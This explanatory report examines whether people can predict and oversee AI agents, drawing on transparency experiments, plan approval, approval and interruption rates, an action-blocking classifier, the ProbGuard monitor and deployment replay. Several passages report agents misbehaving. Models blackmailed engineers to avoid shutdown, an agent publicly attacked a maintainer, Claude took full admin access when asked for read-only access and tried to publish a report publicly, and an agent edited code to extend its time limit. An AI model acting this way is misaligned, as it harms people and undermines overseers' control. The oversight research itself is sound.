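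Training has improved agents' conduct. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training that reduced an older problem, in which models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reported in its assessment of the July incidents that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training had not covered.

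A better-behaved agent can be harder to predict. An overseer who knows that an agent does harm in 80 per cent of runs has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the next run will be harmful, compared with 0.88 bits if the rate is 30 per cent. On Anthropic's simulated test, Mythos 5.1 is therefore much safer than Mythos 5 but slightly harder to predict.

On tasks where an agent rarely fails, its greater reliability also makes it easier to predict whether it will succeed. In one set of tests in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the total failure rate fell from 25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, which reduces the uncertainty about whether the agent will fail from 0.81 bits to 0.07.

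Longer runs can cancel out some of this progress, because small risks at each call add up. An agent with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful action at each call has a 2 per cent chance of doing harm during a 20-call task. A new version with a quarter of that risk per call has about a 13 per cent chance of doing harm during a 540-call task.

A more basic problem is that an agent can pursue the aim its user gave it and still use means she didn't expect. AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions to solve the challenge they had been set, and Anthropic likewise found that its models never departed from their assigned exercises. A less capable agent would have run out of ideas sooner. In a case that Anthropic cites, a volunteer project rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him change his mind. An overseer could easily have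 predicted that the agent wanted its code accepted without foreseeing the attack.

Some failures involve no such determination. The Anthropic study *The Hot Mess of AI* asks whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. An overseer who knows the agent's aim might foresee the first kind of failure if she can also imagine how the agent would pursue it, but knowing the aim won't help her foresee the second.

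An overseer can often be fairly confident about a well-trained agent's aim and, on familiar tasks, about its usual steps. She should be least confident when the obvious way to do the task is blocked. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed, and AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. For example, if an agent is freeing up disk space on a server, and the disk is still nearly full after the logs have been compressed and the temporary files deleted, the administrator should start watching the backups in case the agent deletes them.

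## Whether displays of reasoning and expected outcomes help people predict

The administrator would know better when to watch the backups if she could see why the agent was acting (Level 2 of the SAT model) and what it expected to happen (Level 3). Researchers have compared fuller displays with sparser ones in many experiments, but they have measured different benefits, which are easy to confuse.

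Suppose a display shows that the server agent wants to delete a backup because it has found a newer copy, and that it expects to free 40 gigabytes. The administrator might make a better decision about this deletion because she knows the newer copy is corrupt. She might do better on a test of situation awareness, with questions such as how full the disk is. Or she might predict the agent's next action, such as deleting every other backup that has a newer copy. She could do any one of these without the others. For example, she may correctly refuse the deletion but have no idea what the agent will try instead.

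### An adviser that is wrong a quarter of the time

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The vehicles differed in arrival time, detectability and fuel use, and the importance of each varied by mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could also change a vehicle's scores on these measures. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

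The Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions, and participants knew that it was only "reasonably reliable". When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated the effect of one. Each participant completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one.

| SAT level | What the display showed | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
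| 1 | The proposed vehicle, and how much weight the Recommender gave each capability | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Which vehicle the Recommender considered better on each capability, and which conditions it had taken into account | No | Yes |
| 3 | The effect it expected those conditions to have on each vehicle's scores | No | Yes |

Suppose speed matters most on a mission. One vehicle would take 20 minutes and the other 24, but rain will delay the faster one by 6 minutes. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes the vehicle that will now take 26 minutes. With the low-transparency display, a participant can find the mistake only by working out the times herself. With the high-transparency display, she can also see a bar that still shows 20 minutes and has no rain symbol above it. But she has to compare the bar with the map to notice the omission, and nothing requires her to do that.

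Participants couldn't rely on rejecting every proposal that contained an error, because on some missions the Recommender made a mistake too small to affect its choice. The fuller display added Levels 2 and 3 together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference.

### Hits, correct rejections, sensitivity and bias

The table sorts participants' decisions into the four signal detection categories that Chen and colleagues used. For a set of 100 missions, it applies the average rates of the 64 participants who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence.

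| Per 100 missions | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice (hit), out of 75 | 64 (85%) | 68 (91%) |
| Rejects correct advice (miss), out of 75 | 11 (15%) | 7 (9%) |
| Rejects wrong advice (correct rejection), out of 25 | 18 (72%) | 18 (73%) |
| Accepts wrong advice (false alarm), out of 25 | 7 (28%) | 7 (27%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.36 |

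Sensitivity measures how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice, and bias measures how readily they accept advice, whether right or wrong. Both are calculated using a function, *z*, that converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, 85 per cent gives 1.04 and 28 per cent gives −0.58.

Sensitivity is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), which is 1.04 − (−0.58) = 1.62 with the low-transparency display. Someone who accepted correct and wrong advice equally often would score 0. Bias is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values, or −(1.04 − 0.58)/2 = −0.23, and a negative value means the person leans towards agreeing. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft calculated both measures for each participant and then averaged them, which gives slightly different figures. They found that high transparency raised sensitivity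 from 1.79 to 2.18 and moved bias from −0.23 to −0.40.

The fuller display helped participants tell correct advice from wrong advice, but it also made them more willing to agree. When the advice was wrong, these two effects cancelled out, so participants got no better at rejecting it. If their sensitivity had improved as the table shows and their bias had stayed the same, they would have accepted 89 per cent of the correct advice and rejected 77 per cent of the wrong advice.

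Overall, participants made four to five more right decisions per 100 missions with high transparency. They also decided about a second faster, found the work slightly easier and trusted the Recommender more. The gain in right decisions looks more important because the advice was of little use to participants until they could see the reasons for it. They chose the right vehicle 82 to 84 per cent of the time in 20 practice missions without advice, and about equally often with advice and the low-transparency display, even though they had had more practice by then.

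### Showing how confident the system is

The other 67 participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and the labels were accurate. This information had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, and it didn't make high transparency any more useful.

Participants did pay attention to the Recommender's confidence. When it was highly confident, they accepted more of its correct advice (91 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when it was somewhat confident) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64 per cent, compared with 74 per cent). They became more inclined to accept advice (their bias), but their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (their sensitivity) did not change. These rates mean that they were right about 88 per cent of the time on missions where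 the Recommender was highly confident, whereas they would have been right 90 per cent of the time if they had accepted all its advice.

Confidence ratings can be more useful when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compare their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high but only 25 per cent when it was low, so pilots could improve their results just by rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. An overseer can use such a rating to see when an agent may be mistaken, but she can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

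### Other experiments with advice

Several experiments have found much the same pattern. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, which used the same kind of task, people accepted 94 per cent of correct advice with a high-transparency display and 88 per cent with a medium-transparency one. Transparency had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. It helped most when the adviser was unreliable. With the medium-transparency display, people rejected more correct advice from an unreliable adviser than from a reliable one, but with the high-transparency display this difference disappeared. Transparency can therefore prevent needless refusals, so an overseer would interrupt an agent less often when it is doing its job.

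The IMPACT experiments, named after a US military project, used an agent that proposes plans for a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) measured performance, trust and workload. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a base-defence task and also examined response time and how well people's trust matched the agent's reliability. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people in both studies used the agent's advice more accurately when the display was more transparent, without needing more time or effort to decide.

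The effects of showing uncertainty were less consistent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, reports that Mercado's participants trusted the agent more only when the display included uncertainty. They also rated the display as easier to use when it included uncertainty, whereas participants in an earlier study led by Stowers rated theirs as harder to use.

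*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would study the reasoning more carefully if they had asked to see it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants chose the display for each mission. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They chose high transparency only 41 per cent of the time, although there was no penalty for choosing it, and about a fifth never chose it.

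In the experiment that asked about difficulty, participants tended to choose the fuller display for missions they expected to be hard, but they did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. An overseer with the same habits would look at an agent's reasoning when a task seemed difficult, and could miss an expensive mistake in a task that seemed easy.

Even the fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve sensitivity in either of these experiments. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues therefore pooled them with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. Across all six, high transparency improved hit rates and sensitivity, did not change correct rejections, and increased the bias towards agreeing. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues of a wider range of tasks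 found large benefits to accuracy and medium benefits to speed, but also greater dependence on automation.

### Does transparency make people agree too readily?

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Displays of reasoning should counteract this habit by giving people something to check. But a person who sees a neat graph may take it as a reason to believe the advice and never compare it with the map.

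The most unfavourable result comes from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and other colleagues. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people with a more transparent display showed more automation bias, rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling good advice from bad. The pooled analysis does not seem to include this experiment, since all four of the earlier studies in it found that people were better at telling good advice from bad with high transparency. The analysis may therefore make transparency look somewhat better than all the evidence together would.

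One reply is that a bias towards agreeing is often sensible. If an adviser is right three times out of four and all mistakes are equally bad, a person should lean towards accepting its advice. For someone with a sensitivity of 1.95, the bias that produces the most right decisions is ln(25/75)/1.95, or about −0.56. Even with the high-transparency display, the average participant's bias towards agreeing was weaker than that. By this standard, the display moved people closer to the best bias.

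For an overseer, however, the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. Losing the only backup is far worse than a delay in freeing some space. If accepting wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the best bias in this example is zero, and if it is more harmful than that, the administrator should lean towards refusing. A display that makes her more willing to agree could therefore do harm, even if she makes more correct decisions.

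Designers could try to counteract the bias by reminding people of the consequences of a mistake. An earlier experiment with a similar vehicle task found that people checked advice more, and rejected more of the wrong advice, when the stakes were higher. But Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues raised the stakes in the same way and found no such effect.

Another possibility is that people defer to the recommendation, not the reasoning. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) note that experiments have usually provided the two together, and suggest that it may be better to give people the extra information and let them decide without a recommendation. That could work for a choice between vehicles, but it is harder to apply to an agent that acts, because its overseer needs to know what action it proposes.

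### Mixed results for situation awareness

None of the experiments on the Recommender shows whether people understood the wider situation better. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft state that they did not measure situation awareness, and the studies that measured it have reached different conclusions.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a simulated robot that accompanies foot soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw its reasoning, its projections and their uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in their answers to questions about situation awareness. With about 15 students per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of roughly one standard deviation. Boyce and colleagues conclude that such displays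 could improve situation awareness, but their data neither support this nor rule it out.

A later experiment led by one of the same researchers, Anthony Selkowitz, was more encouraging. According to Bhaskara, participants who saw the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes had better situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. This was the only one of the five studies in her review that measured situation awareness. In some of the others, adding information worsened people's performance, and she suggests that too much may overwhelm them.

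Professional navigators may cope better with detailed displays than students do. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions and shallow water. Koen van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, and recommends giving supervisors this kind of information. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count the study among those that broadly support transparency for experts, but also cite it as a reason for caution when decisions are urgent.

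Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields. They found that transparency tended to help, though the effect varied with the task, the type of agent and how the information was built into the main display. They concluded that transparency helps people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, without adding to their workload. This conclusion does not mention people who only monitor an agent, as the students in the Army experiment did.

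The newest of these experiments appears to contradict the trend mainly because of how its researchers interpreted their data. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once, such as managing fuel and answering radio calls. When software estimated that a pilot had too much to do, it took over one of the tasks or suggested that the pilot hand it over. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. In the other half, the pilots saw only a set of switches. The experimenters froze the simulation at intervals and asked the pilots SAGAT questions.

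Pilots in the study by Vogl and colleagues scored higher on comprehension without the panel (an average of 0.78, versus 0.70 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1) but higher on projection with it (0.63, versus 0.29 without). Vogl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both were better without the panel, and they recommend hiding it during demanding phases of flight. The mistake seems to come from a composite measure on which a higher value means worse projection. They also conclude that the panel increased workload, although the pilots' own workload ratings after each session were almost the same with and without it.

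Letting pilots decide when to hand over a task had a clearer effect. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when they could decide and 0.64 when the software took over by itself. One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had recently been automated, which a pilot who had just operated the switches should remember. This suggests that approving an agent's actions may help an overseer keep track of them.

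### Nobody counted correct predictions of the next action

A high projection score doesn't necessarily mean that a person can predict what the agent will do. For one projection question, Vogl and colleagues asked how many seconds remained until the next request to rate workload. A pilot with a good sense of time could answer correctly without knowing which task the software would take over next.

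None of these experiments lists how accurately people predicted the agent's next action as an outcome. The review of 17 experiments groups its findings under situation awareness, workload and performance, with no separate category for prediction. Some situation awareness questions may well have been about what an agent would do, but a combined score doesn't show how well people answered them. There is decent evidence that transparency helps people make decisions about advice and mixed evidence that it improves situation awareness, but the evidence that it narrows the projection gap is indirect at best.

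The vehicle experiments gave participants no next action to predict. The Recommender had already made its proposal when they saw the display, and the following mission was a new problem. Participants could have learned patterns in its proposals, such as which conditions it tended to overlook, but nobody asked them to predict the next one.

An experimenter could use the same materials to test whether participants can predict the Recommender's choices. After participants complete 50 missions with either display, the experimenter could show them new missions without the Recommender's proposals and ask which vehicle it will choose. The Recommender should be wrong on half of these missions. Otherwise participants could score well by choosing the better vehicle themselves. Hase and Bansal guarded against this flaw in their tests of explanations.

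Vogl and colleagues' panel would suit an even more direct test. It showed a forecast of the pilot's workload five seconds ahead, along with the threshold at which the software would act. A pilot who saw the line approach the threshold could expect the software to intervene but might not know in which task. An experimenter could freeze the simulation at that moment and ask the pilot whether the software will intervene and in which task.

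Unlike the Recommender's graphs, this panel shows the condition under which the software will change what it is doing. For the file-server agent, the equivalent would be a line such as "If the disk is still over 90 per cent full after this step, I will start on the backups". To predict what an agent will do, an overseer probably needs to know this condition more than the reasons for the agent's current step. But the pilots' software followed a fixed rule that its designers could put on a screen, and a language-model agent may have no such rule to display.

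### Automation that acts by itself

Most of the favourable evidence concerns systems that propose something and wait. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that the benefits may not carry over to systems that act. They ran three experiments on the control of nuclear power plants. Transparency improved people's performance in the two experiments that automated individual components, but not in the third, where the automation took control of whole procedures. They advise caution in extending the transparency principle to what they call agent-oriented automation.

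An agent that manages a file server is much more like the automation in that last experiment than like the Recommender. Its overseer has to connect each display with the steps before it and decide whether to step in before the next one, whereas people evaluating a proposal have one question to answer and can find most of what they need in the display. The agent may take three more actions before the overseer understands the reasons for one.

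The layout may have been at fault. The procedure automation had separate displays, so operators may have had to look away from the plant to follow it. The review of 17 experiments also found that results varied with how closely designers had integrated the information into the main display. The results from the ship navigators give some support to this explanation, since they showed effects on situation awareness with a system designed to manoeuvre by itself. But the navigators only had to interpret what the system showed them, which is easier than supervising it through a whole voyage. Many software agents also report their reasoning in a log separate from the files and databases they are changing, so an overseer has to look away from those files and databases to read it.

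## Plan summaries, approval before action and forecasts from past runs

An overseer can ask to see an agent's plan before it acts, instead of following a log while it works. Many programming agents can draft a list of steps for the user to edit or approve before they carry it out. A plan summary is closer to what an overseer needs than a display of reasons, because it describes future actions, but it helps her predict them only if the agent then follows the plan she approved.

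### How an approved plan can lead to an unexpected action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) presents an assistant that works this way. A language model first writes a numbered plan whose main steps can have sub-steps. The user can reword, add, delete or split steps. The model then converts each main step into one tool call and fills in the details, such as an account number. Before each call runs, the user can accept it, comment on it so that the model tries again, or replace it with their own.

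Suppose the file-server agent works like this, and the administrator approves four steps: list the largest files, compress the old logs and test the archives, remove redundant copies, and check the free space. The agent can still surprise her in several ways.

| Source of the surprise | What happens on the server |
|---|---|
| Omitted detail | The "redundant copies" include every backup more than a month old |
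| Hidden assumption | The agent treats a backup as redundant because a newer one exists, but the newer one is corrupt |
| Conversion into tool calls | The agent compresses the logs but never tests the archives, because it makes only one call for that step |
| Replanning after approval | The disk is still 92 per cent full at the end, so the agent adds a fifth step |

She can get the omitted detail by asking which copies the agent means. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar real case. Someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A plan that said only "set up billing access" would have fit either level of access.

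A hidden assumption is harder to catch because the plan contains nothing to correct. In one task that He and colleagues used, the user has a meeting next Wednesday and asks for a flight to Amsterdam and back tomorrow. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, one of the dates is probably wrong. The researchers class the agent's plan as correct, and it may follow the instruction correctly, but it could still take the user to Amsterdam on the wrong day.

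The conversion problem is specific to how an agent turns text into actions. He and colleagues counted a main step with two actions as a fault in the plan, because their assistant might carry out only one. Participants could prevent this by splitting the step, as a tutorial had taught them.

Editing a plan beforehand doesn't prevent the agent from replanning. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

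If an agent has an independent one-in-ten chance of changing its plan at each step, it will follow the approved plan to the end in only about 35 per cent of ten-step runs. It could ask for approval again after every change, but the overseer would then have many more requests to read.

### Reviewing a plan improves the result more than the forecast

He and colleagues tested their assistant with 248 participants on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill and booking a television repair. They compared four versions, in which people could take part in planning, execution, both or neither. At each stage, participants stated whether they trusted the assistant to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust in a plan as well calibrated if the participant trusted one that experts had given full marks or distrusted one with a lower score.

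This question comes closer to testing prediction than most questions in the experiments on displays, because participants have to forecast success. But they could answer it correctly without foreseeing any of the assistant's tool calls, so it doesn't test whether they can predict what the assistant will do next.

Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution, so the assistant did better at the tasks, but it did not make their trust more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans mislead people into trusting an assistant that is wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made participants less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

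The study paired all three high-risk tasks with imperfect plans and all three low-risk tasks with correct ones, so it can't separate the effect of the stakes from that of plan quality. The assistant also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but its plans would presumably look at least as plausible. Because the study kept planning and execution separate, it also doesn't show how well people cope when an agent replans halfway through.

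### Checking how the agent got its answer

If approval beforehand is unreliable, an overseer might learn to predict an agent by studying its traces, the records of its reasoning and actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People had trouble verifying the agent's work from ordinary traces, which are cumbersome. After trying alternatives, the researchers built a new interface and tested it on question-answering tasks. Participants found errors faster with the new interface and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

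The time saved helps someone with many traces to check, but the extra confidence could be harmful, because a person who feels sure will stop looking sooner. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that participants' criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked, so an overseer may have no fixed standard to judge the agent by.

Passi and Singh illustrate how long a trace can be. In a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

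In their own fieldwork, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests programming agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's results were within the permitted error, so the researchers at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its procedure, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

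The plan "compare the flies' average speeds with the light on and off" would have described both methods. Someone who read it and predicted a correct result would have been right by luck. They might then have trusted the agent with the next batch of flies, where one fly could be much less typical.

The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the lines for the two legs on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Ryo could see this at a glance because he knew what the graph should look like before the agent drew it.

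Passi and Singh recommend designing displays around a few cues like this one instead of showing everything the agent does. The administrator of the file server could similarly use a count of the remaining copies of each project. But a cue reveals only the errors that affect it. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. Ryo's graph wouldn't reveal this error, because its lines would still alternate.

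### What approval rates show

Many agents ask for permission before each action, either instead of presenting a plan or in addition to it. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people respond, drawn from its programming agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

An approval rate of 97 per cent might mean that users trust the agent, that they are tired of clicking, or that nearly all the actions are fine. Overseers can't tell which from the rate alone. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of commands, only slightly fewer than someone who approves them all without reading.

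Planting a bad command can show which reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic tried this with 1,053 paid professional testers, changing the text of one permission request partway through a coding session to a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

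That decline looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much chance to get tired. Some may already have had a habit of approving everything, and some may have trusted the agent or failed to recognize the danger. The test also put none of their own files at risk, so people may do better at their own jobs.

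The planted command was deliberately dangerous, so good plans can't explain the result. They may still explain much of the 97 per cent approval rate in ordinary use, where Anthropic expects most requests to be for safe, routine commands. An inattentive overseer can therefore have a high approval rate with a good agent, and nobody will notice the inattention as long as the agent stays good.

The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than single commands. Plans are also easier to judge, since they are written in ordinary language and relate directly to what the user wants. But users may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach. We would need to know whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones, and whether users who approved a plan could say what the agent would then do.

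Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89.0 per cent of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it had let through, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

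Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests wear people down, but notes that the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation of its defences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approving less and interrupting more

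Many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, users also went from interrupting the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops) to around 9 per cent.

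Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation may be partly right, but people who dislike the agent probably stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions differ from typical beginners in more than practice.

Interruptions are also weak evidence of foresight. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. A user can interrupt for any of these reasons after seeing the problem, which is too late if it is an irreversible deletion.

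Claude also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. This helps an overseer because the plan could still go in more than one direction. But the agent has to recognize when it has reached such a point, and in Anthropic's example, the agent did not stop to ask before it tried to publish a report on a public site.

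According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Its users have fewer decisions and can give each more attention, but they also have to predict a longer stretch of its work each time they look away.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists oversight of agents as one of three things the company measures in its own operations. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects this with agents that delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. An approval rate would be a poor measure for outside monitoring. The share of planted commands that overseers catch would be much better,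 because a company can't raise it by making its agents ask for approval more often.

### ProbGuard: a forecast from recorded runs

An overseer can also forecast what an agent will do from what it has done before, without reading its plan. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a program that estimates the chance that a run will end in a specified kind of harm and intervenes before the harm happens.

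For example, a household agent might be forbidden to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first lists the facts that matter for safety, which are the only facts about the kitchen that the model includes: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so three yes-or-no facts give at most eight states. The expert then marks as unsafe the state in which the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen for ten minutes.

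ProbGuard then converts recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts how often each state leads to each of the others. In an example from Wang and colleagues, when the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps, a probability of about 17 per cent. In the household tests, ProbGuard also adds one to the count for every possible transition, so that unseen transitions don't get a probability of zero.

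ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that a run in the current state will never reach the unsafe one. It intervenes if this chance falls below a chosen threshold. In one example, the chance of staying safe is 86 per cent and the threshold is 90 per cent, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before it leaves.

For example, suppose the file server's administrator has records of 48 runs and defines two ordinary states, working in the backup folder and working elsewhere. A run ends when the agent either finishes safely or deletes the last copy of a backup.

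| Current state | Next: elsewhere | Next: backup folder | Next: finished safely | Next: last copy deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere (200 steps) | 140 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Backup folder (20 steps) | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Let *e* be the chance of an eventual loss when the agent is elsewhere, and *b* the chance when it is in the backup folder. Leaving out the extra counts for simplicity, the table gives two equations:

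*e* = 0.7*e* + 0.1*b*

*b* = 0.6*e* + 0.2

The solution is *b* = 0.25 and *e* = 0.083. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when the agent enters the backup folder, where its chance of finishing safely is 75 per cent, but not when it is elsewhere, where the chance is 92 per cent. Three out of four runs that trigger the alarm would have ended safely anyway, so whether the alarm is worth having depends on how much worse a lost backup is than a needless interruption.

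This forecast predicts whether the run will include a disastrous deletion, which is what matters most to the administrator. It doesn't predict which file the agent will compress next.

### How well ProbGuard worked

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. They learned the probabilities from 30 recorded runs of each task. The monitor could either halt the agent or warn it to reconsider.

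| What the monitor did | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halted the agent if its chance of staying safe was below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halted the agent if its chance was below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warned the agent if its chance was below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at the strict threshold prevented nearly all the harm, but mostly because it stopped the agent from doing the work. The warning prevented more harm than halting at 50 per cent and let the agent complete more work. A forecast can therefore be more useful when it gives the agent a chance to change its plan, provided the agent heeds it. An overseer who has to rule out the harm altogether would still need to halt the agent.

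They also tried the method on simulated self-driving software, which contains no language model. With a threshold of 30 per cent, ProbGuard gave no false alarms, and its average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the car broke a rule or crashed, depending on the scenario. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the longest average warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard gave a false alarm on every safe drive. Its warnings at that threshold can't help anyone tell a dangerous drive from a safe one, so only the results at the lower threshold are useful.

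### Replaying real conversations

Recorded runs show how the old model behaved, so they may be of little use after an update. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing the new model on past conversations. The company took about 1.3 million real conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the old model's reply from each, and had the new model write its own. It then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and used the results to predict how common each would be after release.

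OpenAI compared these predictions with what happened for several models in the GPT-5 series. At least half of the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rates, although the worst were wrong by a factor of about ten. The method did better than tests with deliberately difficult prompts. It would also have revealed, before the model's release, the one new kind of misbehaviour that appeared during the study.

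One likely reason for this accuracy is that the models could not easily distinguish replays from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of the real ones and nearly all the tasks in artificial benchmarks.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the recorded tool responses no longer fit once the new model makes a different tool call from the old one. OpenAI therefore had a language model simulate the responses, using the original code files, and the results were hard to distinguish from real runs. Instead of using a simulator, the administrator could restore last month's copy of the server in an isolated environment and give the new model last month's tasks.

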